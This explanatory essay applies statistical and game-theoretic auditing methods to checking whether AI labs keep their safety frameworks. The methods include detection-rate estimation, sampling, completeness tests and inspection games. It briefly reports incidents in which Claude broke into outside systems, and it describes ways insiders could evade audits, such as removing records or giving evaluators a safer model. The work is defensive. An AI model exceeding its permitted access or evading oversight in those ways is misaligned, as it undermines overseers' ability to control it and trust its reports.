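Suppose a regulator assigns inspectors to similar plants by lot. A veteran reports violations on 30% of visits and a novice on 15%. The plants are alike on average, so the novice must be missing at least half of the violations. To apply this idea to real data, the researcher estimates two equations together. One predicts whether a violation exists, from the traits of the plant. The other predicts whether the inspector finds it, from the traits of the inspector. A clean report can then arise in two ways:

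chance of a clean report = chance of no violation + (chance of a violation × chance that the inspector misses it)

A plant may get a clean inspection report because it had no violations or because the inspector missed them. Simply counting reported violations amounts to assuming the first explanation every time. Feinstein's model uses the results of inspectors who find more violations to estimate how many clean reports have each explanation.

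Feinstein applied this method to nuclear safety in *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (1989), before he published its general form. Using data from more than a thousand Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspections, he modeled how often violations occurred, corrected for those that inspectors missed, and allowed for violations that persisted from one inspection to the next. This let him rank plants by how prone they were to violations and study how detection rates varied among inspectors. He also studied how undetected violations related to "abnormal occurrences", the regulator's term for incidents that matter for public safety. An incident can come to light even if every inspector missed the violation behind it, so incidents offer a partly independent check on the model's estimate of undetected violations.

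The clearest numbers come from Feinstein's work on tax. *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection* (Feinstein, 1991) uses 2,267 US tax returns from 1982 and 3,050 from 1985, all audited in unusual depth for a research program. In each year, 43 examiners had handled at least 15 of the returns. Some found evasion in about a quarter of their cases and others in more than 90%. Large differences remained after Feinstein adjusted for the kinds of taxpayer each examiner audited. He estimated that the average examiner found about half of the hidden income, so total evasion was roughly 1.95 times what the audits uncovered.

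The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had used a different method to estimate unpaid tax for 1987 at $84.9 billion, close to Feinstein's $83.7 billion. It had sent some returns back to examiners who could see extra records about the taxpayers, and measured how much more they found. Because the two methods were so different, their agreement supports the total better than either estimate would alone.

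### What the best inspector misses

Feinstein acknowledges the main weakness of his method. The researcher observes only the product of the evasion rate and the detection rate, so common evasion with poor detection can look the same as rare evasion with good detection. Differences among examiners show which ones find more evasion, but not how much they miss. To estimate an absolute rate, Feinstein in effect identifies the best examiners and measures the others against them.

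The method measures misconduct that a good examiner catches and a poor one misses. It provides little information about misconduct that would fool all of them. If an insider forges a document so well that no examiner would question it, the forgery lowers everyone's detection rate equally and creates no differences among examiners, so it hardly affects the estimate. Feinstein also finds it troubling that, in his estimates, examiners were slightly worse at finding overstated deductions than undeclared income. Deductions leave a paper trail, so overstated ones should be easier to find.

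Comparisons among inspectors can also mislead if the better ones go to different places. Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen (2025), in *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity*, found that less experienced US nuclear inspectors disproportionately go to plants far from the regulator's regional offices. A remote plant's short list of violations could therefore reflect good management or an inexperienced inspector. A researcher can adjust for distance, but not for every other way remote plants might differ. Amore and colleagues also found that staff scored slightly better in emergency training where inspectors had more experience. Experienced inspectors may therefore prevent some violations as well as find more of them, which makes it even harder to separate the violation rate from the detection rate, as Feinstein tried to do.

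Regional totals have the same ambiguity. *Nuclear Power Plants*, a news item from the Society of Environmental Journalists, describes a US Government Accountability Office (GAO) study that found the number of safety violations varied dramatically by region. The GAO attributed this to inconsistent enforcement. Someone with only the violation counts might have concluded that some regions had worse plants.

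### The cases that fraud examiners solve

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) has the largest collection of solved cases. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 frauds that people committed against their own employers in 143 countries and territories. The survey records how somebody first discovered each one:

| How the fraud first came to light | Share of cases |
|---|---|
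| Tip | 43% |
| Internal audit | 15% |
| Management review | 13% |
| Accident | 4% |
| External audit | 2% |

Employees supplied 55% of the tips, and customers and vendors supplied most of the rest. The typical fraud ran for 12 months before anyone found it. Frauds by more senior people lasted longer, with a median of 8 months for ordinary employees, 14 for managers, and 23 for owners and executives. Frauds that involved falsifying the company's financial statements lasted 24 months.

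These people concealed what they did in all but 11% of the cases. They created false paper documents in 39% of cases and altered electronic ones in 28%. The employee in the running example, who files an old test result under a new checkpoint's name, would be using one of the most common methods in the survey.

Among the frauds in ACFE's survey, tips exposed 43% and external audits 2%. The survey can't show what share of all frauds each method catches, because it omits frauds that nobody found. ACFE asked each examiner to describe the largest fraud they had recently investigated, and accepted only completed investigations with a reasonably certain culprit. The results would look the same whether the 2,402 cases were half of all comparable frauds or a twentieth. If they were half, tips would have exposed about 21% of the total and external audits 1%. If they were a twentieth, tips would have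 exposed about 2% and external audits 0.1%.

The 12-month median also covers only frauds that were detected. Schemes that are still running, or that ended undetected when the culprit retired, aren't in the data, so the true median could be much longer.

External auditors are probably also better at detection than these figures suggest. The median loss was $104,000, which is too small to matter in a large company's accounts, and external auditors mostly look for errors that do matter. Only 2% of respondents were external auditors, while 22% were internal auditors, which may have skewed the cases they described. Still, the survey gives little reason to think that an annual outside audit, on its own, finds much of what insiders hide.

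ACFE members also estimate that organizations lose 5% of their revenue to fraud. This is a professional guess about cases they have mostly never seen, though people often quote it as a measurement.

Even when misconduct is discovered, it doesn't always become public. The victims referred only 54% of the cases to law enforcement. Among those that did not, 35% gave fear of bad publicity as a reason. An AI lab that found a falsified safety test would have the same motive to deal with it privately.

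### Could anyone repeat these studies on AI labs?

The method Dyck and colleagues used to estimate undetected corporate fraud can't currently be applied to AI labs, mainly because there are too few labs. They started with 2,757 companies, yet one of their two preferred measures was based on only seven frauds among Arthur Andersen's former clients. Only twelve AI companies had published a safety framework by May 2025.

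Counting releases instead of companies gives a larger sample, but the estimate could still be very imprecise. Suppose an unusually strict reviewer examines 30 releases and finds three deviations, while ordinary reviewers examine another 30 and find one. The ordinary reviewers' detection rate is one third of the strict reviewer's, the same ratio as in the Andersen study, but the 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from below 1% to above 400%. The result is therefore consistent with ordinary reviewers missing almost everything or doing better than the strict reviewer. The real uncertainty is even greater because releases from the same lab share staff and habits, so ten releases from one lab provide less information than one release from each of ten labs.

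Feinstein's method has different requirements, which labs also don't meet. He had dozens of examiners who each handled many similar cases under the same rules. No comparable group of reviewers inspects AI labs repeatedly. If one existed, its organizers could assign reviewers to releases at random from the start, which would avoid the problem with the nuclear inspectors.

The IRS approach of re-examining the same cases with better information is the easiest to copy, and Anthropic has already done something close to it. Its first scan for cases in which Claude had broken into outside systems found three incidents, and later, wider searches brought the total to four. The first scan caught 75% of the incidents now known. As in the Andersen study, that is the most it could have caught, because the wider searches may have missed some too. The figure is also based on only four incidents, all of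 them accidents that no employee was trying to hide. Still, a lab or a reviewer could do the same with release files by rechecking a sample that had already passed review, this time with access to the raw logs.

Vague standards are another obstacle. Accounting rules are detailed, and researchers have thousands of restatements to study, each a dated public admission that an earlier figure was wrong. Anthropic's 2024 admission that it had finished some evaluations late resembles a restatement, but labs haven't published enough such corrections over time to analyze. Even where the records are good, Dyck and colleagues' best estimates of the share of companies misbehaving in a given year range from 2.5% to 41%, depending on how misconduct is defined. For AI labs, critics and companies still disagree about whether some of the best-known cases were deviations.

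### Would detection at a lab be better or worse?

The people who would hide a deviation at a lab are unusually well placed to do it. They understand the test systems, and some built them. Executives sign the approvals, and ACFE found that frauds by executives lasted almost three times as long as those by ordinary employees. Labs also replace models quickly. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in September, so a falsified test that took the typical 12 months to surface would do so long after the lab had replaced the model.

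Detection also depends on whether anyone gains from looking. The Andersen study has some evidence of this. For shareholder lawsuits, the estimated detection rate was 0.47 among large companies but 0.29 among small ones. Dyck and colleagues attribute the gap to lawyers having less reason to sue a company that can't pay much. California's SB 53 gives private lawyers no such reason, since only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty when a lab breaks its own framework.

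Misconduct is in some ways easier to detect at AI labs than in other fields. Labs run their tests on computers that can log every step, whereas many of the frauds in ACFE's survey involved paper. AI also attracts intense attention from journalists and campaigners, and some employees care about safety enough to speak up. But the logs help only those outsiders who can see them, and journalists mostly depend on insiders to tell them where to look.

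### A ceiling, but no range

Nobody can defend a figure for the share of labs or releases with a concealed deviation. Borrowing the 10% from the Andersen study would be a mistake, because it describes how often managers of listed companies misled investors around the turn of the century, and those managers had different temptations and opportunities from people at AI labs.

The detection rate is slightly easier to estimate. It is reasonable to assume that no more than about a third of concealed deviations at AI labs come to light. About two thirds of the frauds at companies in the Andersen study stayed hidden, even though those companies had compulsory annual audits, a regulator with investigators, and lawyers and short sellers who could make money by exposing them. Outsiders who want to know whether a lab kept its safety promises have much weaker versions of these, or none. Feinstein's tax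 figure of one half is too optimistic a benchmark because it applies to returns that an examiner had already selected and gone through in depth, and nobody routinely does that to a lab's release files. The one-third limit is based on analogy and could be wrong if labs keep good logs or employees speak out. There is no comparable argument for a lower limit. The 6% in the model of chief executives is the lowest figure here, but the rate at labs could be lower still.

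The difference in detection rates matters when no falsified test results are publicly known. If each falsified result had a one-in-three chance of becoming public, independently of the others, the chance of hearing about none of seven would be about 6%. Hearing of none would therefore be fairly good evidence that there were no more than seven. At a detection rate of 6%, there would have to be 46 falsified results for hearing of none to be that unlikely.

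## How large a sample would catch a hidden deviation?

Nobody can work out from past cases how often hidden deviations at AI labs come to light. But before checking a lab's records, an auditor can calculate the chance of finding a deviation, given assumptions about how common deviations are and how well insiders have hidden them. The calculation is simplest when staff have broken rules but hidden nothing.

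### The chance of drawing at least one

Suppose 5% of a lab's test runs deviate from its safety framework, perhaps because engineers ran them on the wrong checkpoint. The test runs are the population, meaning the full set of items from which the auditor draws a sample. One random draw has a 95% chance of landing on a sound run. In a large population that chance hardly changes from draw to draw, so two draws both miss with probability 0.95 × 0.95, and n draws all miss with probability 0.95ⁿ. The detection probability is the chance that the audit finds at least one deviation. If a share p of the population deviates:

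detection probability = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 59 draws, the chance of missing every time is just under 5%, so the detection probability is 95%. Food inspectors plan their work with the same formula. FSIS's *Number of Samples Required to Detect Violations with Predefined Probabilities* (2020), from the US Food Safety and Inspection Service, derives it and lists sample sizes like these:

| Share of items that deviate | Sample for a 95% chance | Sample for a 99% chance |
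|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

In one review, METR traced 100 random messages. A random sample of that size has a 95% chance of including at least one deviation if 3% of items deviate.

The formula doesn't include the size of the population. GAO's *Statistical Sampling*, a guide for the agency's own evaluators, says that a larger population doesn't need a proportionally larger sample. In one of its examples, the evaluators need 91 items from a population of 1,000, 99 from 10,000, and 100 from 20,000 or more. An auditor can therefore draw the same 59 items whether a lab has ten thousand test runs or ten million, which makes sampling practical for the large logs that labs keep.

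The formula holds only if the auditor draws items at random from the whole population and staff can't predict which ones. Suppose all the deviating runs belong to one of twelve releases, and the auditor saves time by taking all 59 runs from three releases. The chance of finding a deviation is then at most one in four, because nine of the twelve releases go unchecked.

### What a clean sample rules out

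Auditors use discovery sampling when they expect a problem to be rare and want to know whether it exists at all, such as a single instance of fraud, according to AccountingTools' *Discovery sampling definition*. The auditor chooses a confidence level and the lowest error rate that would be unacceptable, then calculates the sample size. If the sample contains no errors, the auditor concludes that the true error rate is below the chosen one.

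An auditor who wants to know how common a problem is needs a different kind of sample. In GAO's example, evaluators check 100 requests to a supply depot and find that 36 went unfilled because the item was out of stock. From this, they can estimate that the depot failed to fill between 26% and 46% of all requests. For a safety rule that should never be broken, finding the first deviation matters more than estimating a precise rate.

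An auditor who checks 300 items and finds no deviations can be 95% confident that no more than 1.0% of the population deviates, according to McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, which reproduces figures from a US audit guide. That limit rises to 1.6% if the auditor finds one deviation and 2.1% if they find two.

A 1% limit would still allow 100 deviations in a population of 10,000 test runs. The running example involves a single falsified result, and a random sample of 300 runs has only a 3% chance of including it. To raise that chance to 95%, the auditor would have to check 9,500 runs. Random sampling is therefore good at finding repeated deviations, such as a team routinely testing the wrong checkpoint, but poor at finding a single falsified result.

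### A dozen releases

When the population is small, each draw noticeably changes the share of deviating items among those left. If D of N items deviate, the first draw misses with probability (N − D)/N, the second with probability (N − D − 1)/(N − 1), and so on. The product of these probabilities is the chance that every draw misses.

Suppose a lab makes 12 releases in a year, one of which deviates, and an auditor checks four of them. The chance of missing the deviation is:

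11/12 × 10/11 × 9/10 × 8/9 = 8/12

The auditor therefore has a one-in-three chance of drawing the release that deviates. The large-population formula gives 29%, which is slightly too low. Checking 11 of the 12 releases raises the chance to 92%, so an auditor who wants 95% has to check all 12.

Release decisions are few and each one matters, so an auditor should examine every one. Even if each of the 12 releases required 12 tests, that would be only 144 results. Sampling makes sense for the logs and test runs behind these decisions, because there may be millions of them.

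For some questions, the auditor needn't sample the logs either. IAASB's *The Auditor’s Responsibilities Relating to Fraud in an Audit of Financial Statements* (2025), an international auditing standard known as ISA 240, suggests using automated tools to test every item in a population. At a lab, a short program could compare the checkpoint identifier on every test log with the one in the release system. The auditor could then sample only for questions that need human judgment, such as whether staff ran a test properly.

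### When the auditor sees the item but misses the deviation

The formulas so far assume that the auditor recognizes every deviation on sight. This is reasonable for a missing signature, but much less so for a forged test result. The recognition rate, q, is the chance that an auditor who examines a deviating item sees that it deviates. A draw now succeeds only if it lands on a deviating item and the auditor recognizes it, so:

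detection probability = 1 − (1 − pq)ⁿ

Suppose 5% of items deviate and the auditor recognizes 30% of the deviations they examine. Each draw then has a 1.5% chance of finding a deviation, and a sample of 59 has about a 59% chance of finding at least one, down from 95% if the auditor recognized every deviation. The auditor would need 199 items to get back to 95%.

A low recognition rate also means an auditor can conclude less from a clean sample. If the auditor recognizes every deviation, 59 clean items rule out a deviation rate above 5% at 95% confidence, but if the auditor recognizes only 30% of deviations, the same sample rules out only rates above about 17%. An auditor who reports the 5% limit without mentioning recognition overstates the evidence.

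This formula is still optimistic because it assumes each item gives the auditor an independent chance to spot the problem. If insiders forge every record in the same way, an auditor who doesn't know the trick will miss every forgery. If there is a 30% chance that the auditor knows it, the probability of detection with 59 items is 30% of 95%, or about 29%, and no sample can raise it above 30%.

FRC's *ISA (UK) 530 (Updated September 2025)* (2025), the UK audit regulator's standard on sampling, distinguishes "sampling risk" from "non-sampling risk". Sampling risk is the risk that the auditor would reach a different conclusion from the sample than from checking everything in the same way. Non-sampling risk is the risk of reaching a wrong conclusion for any other reason, including failure to recognize a deviation. Checking all 12 releases removes the sampling risk. But if one release deviates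 and the recognition rate is 30%, the auditor still has only a 30% chance of finding it.

The recognition rate depends heavily on what the auditor does with each item. In the running example, the file with the falsified result looks complete, so an auditor who only reads files has a recognition rate close to zero, and reading more of them won't help. An auditor who reruns the test on the released model is much more likely to catch the falsified result. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI labs, and from the second level upward they expect auditors to reproduce a sample of the lab's own tests.

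Suppose reading a file takes one hour and exposes 5% of forgeries, while rerunning a test takes ten hours and exposes 90%. If 5% of results are forged, an auditor with 590 hours could read 590 files and have a 77% chance of detecting a forgery, or rerun 59 tests and have a 93% chance. These figures are invented, and reading could be the better choice if it were faster or if reruns were less reliable. But if reading can't expose this kind of forgery at all, rerunning is better however long it takes.

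A reviewer's access and incentives also affect how often they recognize a deviation. Homewood and colleagues warn that reviewers who see only high-level material, such as organization charts and board minutes, may be unable to identify compliance gaps. System logs and the reviewer's own tests give much more detailed evidence. Homewood and colleagues also note that auditors want to keep large clients, which can make their reviews too favorable. An auditor who would rather not find a problem presumably has a lower recognition rate.

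Nobody has measured the recognition rate for reviews of AI labs, and the 30% is only an illustration. As a rough comparison, Feinstein estimated that the average tax examiner found about half of the hidden income, but those examiners worked in a mature field with detailed rules. A lab and its auditor could measure the rate by having a separate team plant false records in test files and counting how many the auditor finds. If the auditor found 9 of 30, the estimate would be 30%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 15% to 49%. The lab and auditor would still learn little about how often the auditor recognizes tricks that the planting team hadn't thought of.

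### Items missing from the list

Insiders can also keep deviating items out of the population before the auditor draws a sample. Suppose 500 of 10,000 test runs deviate, and insiders remove 400 of them from the list. The auditor then receives a list of 9,600 runs, of which 100 deviate, so the deviation rate has fallen from 5% to 1.04%.

With a recognition rate of 30%, a sample of 59 has a detection probability of about 17%, and the auditor would need roughly 950 items to get back to 95%. If insiders remove all 500 deviations from the list, no sample of any size can find one. The table gives the detection probability for 59 items when 5% of the original population deviates.

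| Recognition rate | Nothing removed | 80% of deviating items removed | All deviating items removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 46% | 0% |
| 50% | 78% | 27% | 0% |
| 30% | 59% | 17% | 0% |
| 10% | 26% | 6% | 0% |

A list can be incomplete without any dishonesty. Anthropic's first scan for break-ins by Claude missed the January incident for this reason, and rereading the same transcripts more carefully would never have found it. In a simpler example from GAO, evaluators estimate the average weight of the agency's male employees by weighing a large sample. Their answer could be very precise, but if they drew the sample from a year-old list, it would be the average for the wrong group of people.

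An AI lab has many models that could be missing from a list. Brundage and colleagues point out that a lab usually has several checkpoints of a model, along with internal research models, early versions for partners, and versions for particular customers. They call it "portfolio blindness" when an audit correctly finds that the best-known system is well controlled but misses a riskier one. They expect auditors to miss undisclosed training runs and problems in unsampled systems even at their second level of assurance, which takes months and includes samples of training and testing logs.

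### Tracing back to the list

A completeness test checks that the list leaves nothing out, and its direction is crucial. An auditor who picks items from the list and looks up their records learns whether the listed items are real. This can't reveal an item that someone has removed. To find missing items, the auditor has to start somewhere else and work back to the list:

1. Choose a trail that the people who prepared the list don't control, such as bills for computing power, the job scheduler's log, or the model names that customers can call.
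2. Draw entries from that trail at random.
3. Look for each entry on the list.
4. Investigate every entry that isn't there.

In the example above, insiders removed 400 of the 10,000 test runs, so 4% of the entries in an intact job log have no match on the list. An auditor who traces 59 random log entries back to the list has a 91% chance (1 − 0.96⁵⁹) of finding at least one missing run. The ordinary sample of the same size had a 17% chance. Removing more deviating runs lowers the ordinary sample's chance but raises that of the completeness test. If the insiders remove all 500, the ordinary sample can't find any, but the completeness test has a 95% chance of finding a missing run.

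The completeness test also largely avoids the recognition problem, since the auditor only has to check whether an entry is on the list. Someone still has to explain each gap, because a missing run may have crashed after two seconds. If sloppy bookkeeping leaves hundreds of harmless gaps, a deliberate one is easier to explain away.

This method could expose the falsified result in the running example. The file looks complete, but the failed twelfth test did run on the new checkpoint. If the job scheduler recorded that run, its log has an entry with no matching result in the file. An auditor who traced every scheduled test of the released checkpoint would find the unmatched entry, unless the insiders had also altered the log.

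The test's reliability depends on how independent the audit trail is from the lab. Brundage and colleagues suggest compute accounting, which involves checking whether a lab's use of computing power matches what it has disclosed. A mismatch might mean that the lab doesn't fully understand its own activities, or that someone is trying to mislead the auditors. They acknowledge that this is technically difficult, and that auditors working at lower levels of assurance will probably have to trust the lab's figures. Compute accounting is also better suited to finding a hidden training run, which uses a lot of computing power, than a hidden test, which may use very little.

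FRC's sampling standard requires auditors to gather evidence that the population they sample from is complete. If they can't check a selected item, for example because the lab has lost the paperwork, and no suitable alternative check is available, they have to count it as a deviation. They may replace an item only if the check doesn't apply to it, as with a properly canceled payment. Without this rule, staff could delete an awkward record and offer the auditor a cleaner one. Under IAASB's fraud standard, auditors may also need to consider whether the data stayed intact at every stage of processing. The standard suggests extracting the data directly from the company's systems to reduce the risk of manipulation.

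### Looking harder where the risk is

An auditor who knows where deviations are likely can do much better than giving every item an equal chance of selection. In stratified sampling, the auditor divides the population into groups of similar items and samples each group separately. Suppose 50 of a lab's 10,000 test runs deviate. Of these, 40 are among the 500 runs on models close to a danger threshold, where a bad result would have serious consequences, and 10 are among the other 9,500. The detection probabilities below assume that the auditor recognizes every deviation in the sample.

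| How the auditor spends 59 draws | If 40 deviations are near a threshold | If all 50 are elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all 10,000 runs | 26% | 26% |
| 40 near a threshold, 19 elsewhere | 97% | 10% |
| All 59 near a threshold | More than 99% | 0% |

Sampling only from the risky group gives the best chance of catching a deviation if the auditor has guessed correctly that it is there, but no chance if it is elsewhere. Under the FRC's standard, the results also apply only to that stratum, so the auditor can't extend them to the rest of the population. The split sample is only slightly less likely to catch a deviation in the risky group, and it keeps some chance of catching one elsewhere.

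Risk-weighted sampling is a smoother version of the same idea, in which an item's chance of selection rises with its risk. Financial auditors often sample individual dollars and check the transactions that contain them, so larger transactions are more likely to be checked. An auditor at a lab could sample hours of computing time in the same way. If one training run used 20% of the lab's computing hours, a random sample of 20 hours would have a 99% chance of including part of that run, compared with a 2% chance of including the run in a random sample of 20 from 1,000 training jobs.

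An auditor who weights the sample by computing time would almost never select a small safety test. For tests, the auditor could instead give more weight to models near a threshold, repeated runs of the same test, and results from the last days before a release. IAASB's standard similarly requires auditors to test accounting entries made at the end of a reporting period, because people often make fraudulent entries then. The equivalent moment at a lab is just before a launch, when a failed test would cause a delay.

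### Forgery and collusion

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board recently revised its fraud standard in response to concern about the auditor's role in detecting fraud (IAASB, 2025). The new version applies to audits of periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026, and the UK's Financial Reporting Council published a matching version in April (FRC, 2026). These rules cover company accounts and don't bind reviewers of an AI lab's safety framework, but they reflect long experience with people who falsify records.

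According to the standard, even a properly conducted audit may fail to detect a serious fraud. Auditors aim for "reasonable assurance", which is high but not absolute. Methods that are good at finding errors may not find fraud. Forgery makes detection harder, and collusion makes it harder still because several people can supply matching false evidence. Fraud by managers is more likely to go undetected than fraud by ordinary employees, since managers can often alter records or override the controls meant to stop them.

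The standard requires auditors to investigate a possible forgery only if something makes them doubt that a document is genuine. The warning signs it lists include duplicate serial numbers, missing information, and an electronic file that someone edited after its supposed completion date. A careful forger would avoid all of these, so a reviewer who followed the standard exactly could still accept the falsified test result in the running example. For a release gate, it would be better to require a few checks designed to expose forgeries, such as rerunning tests that the auditor chooses.

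When auditors suspect fraud, the standard directs them to get better evidence as well as more of it. They can seek confirmation from third parties, compare several independent sources, or bring in forensic specialists. These measures can raise the recognition rate, which matters more than sample size when many records share the same forgery.

The standards are stricter about what auditors must do after they find a deviation. A small fraud by a senior manager ordinarily counts as serious whatever the sum involved, because it casts doubt on everything else the manager controls. The FRC's sampling standard requires auditors to investigate the cause of each deviation and states that deviations may be intentional. If several share a feature, such as a location or time period, the auditor may decide to check every item that has it. A lab that admitted to one falsified test would probably describe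 it as an isolated case. Under the sampling standard, an auditor could accept that only in extremely rare circumstances, after doing enough extra work to be highly certain that the rest of the population was unaffected. In practice, that would mean rechecking the other results the same people had filed or approved.

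## What changes when the lab knows how it will be checked?

The sampling formulas treat deviations as fixed. If 5% of test runs deviate, the auditor either draws one of them or doesn't. But people at a lab who know how an auditor works can move a deviation to where the auditor won't look, wait until the auditor has left, or decide that deviating isn't worth the risk. Game theorists call this an inspection game, in which an inspector with limited time checks a party that may gain from breaking a rule and will try to hide any violation. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the field to work on arms control in the 1960s and treats it as an extension of statistical testing to cases where the other side can manipulate the data.

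### Two sites and one inspector

Suppose a lab tests its models at two sites, A and B, and an inspector can visit one of them each quarter and will find any violation there. If the inspector always goes to A, the lab can cheat at B without risk. If the inspector alternates, the lab still knows which site will be visited and can cheat at the other. If the inspector tosses a coin, cheating at either site has a 50% chance of being detected, and the lab can't improve its odds by studying past visits.

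Whether 50% is enough depends on the stakes. The lab expects to lose by cheating if:

detection probability > gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives the same threshold for a state that might break an arms control treaty. If a violation at either site is worth $10 million to the lab and getting caught costs it $30 million, the threshold is 10 ÷ (10 + 30), or 25%, so the coin toss is more than enough to deter the lab.

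Now suppose cheating at A is worth $30 million, because the lab tests its most valuable models there. The threshold for A rises to 50%, while B stays at 25%. The two add up to 75%, so one visit per quarter can still deter cheating at both sites, but the inspector should favor A. If the inspector goes to A 60% of the time, the lab expects to lose $6 million by cheating at either site. But if the penalty falls to $10 million, the thresholds become 75% and 50%. These add up to 125%, so one visit per quarter can't deter cheating at both sites, however often the inspector chooses each one. The inspector would need to average at least 1.25 visits per quarter.

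A low recognition rate has the same effect as fewer visits. If the inspector recognizes only 30% of violations at the site they visit, the detection probability with the coin toss is 15%. The table shows how large a penalty has to be at different detection probabilities.

| Detection probability | Penalty needed, as a multiple of the gain | Largest gain that a $1 million penalty deters |
|---|---|---|
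| 50% | 1 | $1 million |
| 33% | 2 | $500,000 |
| 15% | 5.7 | $176,000 |
| 6% | 15.7 | $64,000 |

California can collect at most $1 million for a single violation of SB 53. Even if a third of concealed deviations came to light, which is probably optimistic, that fine alone would deter only violations worth less than $500,000 to the lab. Delaying a major model by a week would presumably cost a leading lab far more. The penalty in the formula also includes everything else the lab loses when it gets caught, such as customers, staff and the cost of lawsuits, so the real deterrent may be much larger than the fine, though it is also much harder to predict.

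### Announce the rate and hide the date

Avenhaus uses ticket inspection on public transport to explain why both sides end up acting randomly. If every passenger paid, the operator would stop inspecting to save money. Passengers would then stop paying, and inspections would become worthwhile again. The two sides balance when the inspection rate equals the fare divided by the fine. With a fare of €3 and a fine of €60, the operator would check 5% of trips, and a fare dodger would pay as much on average as an honest passenger.

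In 1997, Munich's city treasurer complained that the city's ticket inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus found that the actual inspection rate was close to the one his model recommends. He suggests that the inspections worked poorly partly because habitual fare dodgers recognized the inspectors before any checking began, so the checks weren't really random.

An inspector can do better by announcing an inspection rate and credibly committing to it. In these models, the other side then complies, because it can't hope that the inspector will get complacent and stop checking. Commitment is especially useful when inspections can raise false alarms. Avenhaus's treaty model has an equilibrium in which the state always complies if the inspector commits, but not otherwise. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) also assumes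 that inspectors tell the inspected party their procedures in advance. A reviewer can therefore tell a lab how often they will check and by what method, as long as the lab can't predict when they will come or which items they will choose.

Random timing is hard to get right because a lab can count visits. Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, solves the general case, in which an inspector spreads a limited number of visits over a longer period. Suppose there is one visit in three months, and the lab loses as much if caught as it gains from a successful violation. If the visit is equally likely in each month, the lab can wait for it and then cheat safely unless it comes in the last month, so this works two times out of three. From von Stengel's formula, the inspector's best plan is a 25% chance of visiting in each of the first two months and a 50% chance in the last. This lowers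 the lab's expected gain from two thirds of the value of a violation to one half.

The lab still gains, because it knows it is safe from inspection once the visit is over. The inspector could remove that safe period by making a separate random draw each month, so that a visit in March would not change the chance of one in April. At these stakes, the chance of a visit each month would need to be just over 50%, which averages slightly more than one and a half visits over three months. The extra deterrence would require more visits and make the budget less predictable.

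Nuclear inspectors decide how much to check based on the chance of detection they want. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, first defines how much missing material matters, such as 8 kg of plutonium, and how quickly inspectors should detect the loss. It then chooses sample sizes to reach a required detection probability, usually 90% (high), 50% (medium) or 20% (low). A reviewer of AI labs could set a similar target, such as a 90% chance of detecting within a month that one of the test results for a release was falsified. That would be more informative than promising to check a fixed number of files.

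Inspectors' speed matters because a violator can gain more the longer a violation goes undetected. In another of Avenhaus's models, a thorough inspection at the end of the year always finds any violation, but until then the violator profits every day. The annual inspection alone deters cheating only if the penalty exceeds the profit from a full year of it. Otherwise, inspectors also need to visit during the year, even if those visits are less thorough. A lab that skips a safety test gets much of the benefit in the weeks after launch, so an annual review would come too late to take much of it away.

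### Cleaner air every sixth day

To save money, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lets many sites that monitor particulate pollution operate only one day in six. It publishes the calendar a year ahead, which has created a large accidental test of predictable inspections. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite measurements to examine pollution on the other five days at 1,193 monitoring sites in 563 counties from 2001 to 2013.

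Pollution was 1.6% higher on days when the monitors were off, about as large as the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. Nothing else in nature or business is likely to follow a six-day cycle, and two further checks also suggest that people were responding to the schedule. Zou found no gap at sites that monitored every day. At 490 sites, a gap of about 2.1% disappeared after the EPA retired a monitor, mostly because pollution rose on the days when the monitor would have been on.

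The most important result, which the average hides, is that people changed their behavior mainly when the reading could get the county into trouble. The gap was more than 7% when the county's pollution in the previous month had exceeded the annual standard, and there was almost no gap when its air was well below the limit. If AI labs behave similarly, reviewers have good reason to sample more heavily from models close to a danger threshold.

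Local governments seem to have helped. On days when the monitors were on, they were 10% more likely to issue a public air quality warning, which asks people to drive less and save energy. This probably involved no falsified data. A lab could do something similar by assigning its most careful staff to the releases it expects a reviewer to examine. Every record the reviewer saw would be accurate, but the reviewer would overestimate how carefully the lab handled its other releases.

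More frequent monitoring reduced the problem. At sites that monitored one day in three, the gap was less than 0.3% and not statistically significant, though Zou found signs that people could still exploit that schedule in some places. Daily monitoring cost about $41,000 a year per site, compared with $21,000 for monitoring one day in six. The EPA Office of Inspector General (2025) reports that some sites still follow predictable schedules of one day in three, six or 12.

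### Cars that knew the test and auditors who knew the list

Volkswagen used its knowledge of the official emissions test to cheat on it. In September 2015, US regulators announced that the company's diesel cars contained software that detected the test from signs such as steering and speed. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during the test and reduced them on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Repeating the test would not have exposed the fraud, because it accurately measured what the cars emitted under test conditions. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. An AI lab could cheat in a similar way by giving evaluators a safer model than the one it releases, so a reviewer needs a way to confirm that the two are the same.

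Even a well-designed random sample fails if someone leaks it. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board checks US audit firms by inspecting some of their audits each year. In 2015, an employee left the board for KPMG, one of the largest firms, and took confidential inspection plans. People still at the board later passed on more. KPMG staff used the lists to review the selected audits and improve the paperwork before the inspectors arrived. In 2017, a KPMG partner who had received a tip reported the scheme, and in 2019 KPMG agreed to pay $50 million to settle SEC charges.

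The leak helped KPMG because the list of audits to be inspected existed months before the inspections. A reviewer of an AI lab could avoid this by choosing which records to check on the day of the review, after the lab has locked them. The lab and the reviewer may also hire from the same small group of experts, as KPMG and its regulator did. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people moving between AI companies and auditors in either direction.

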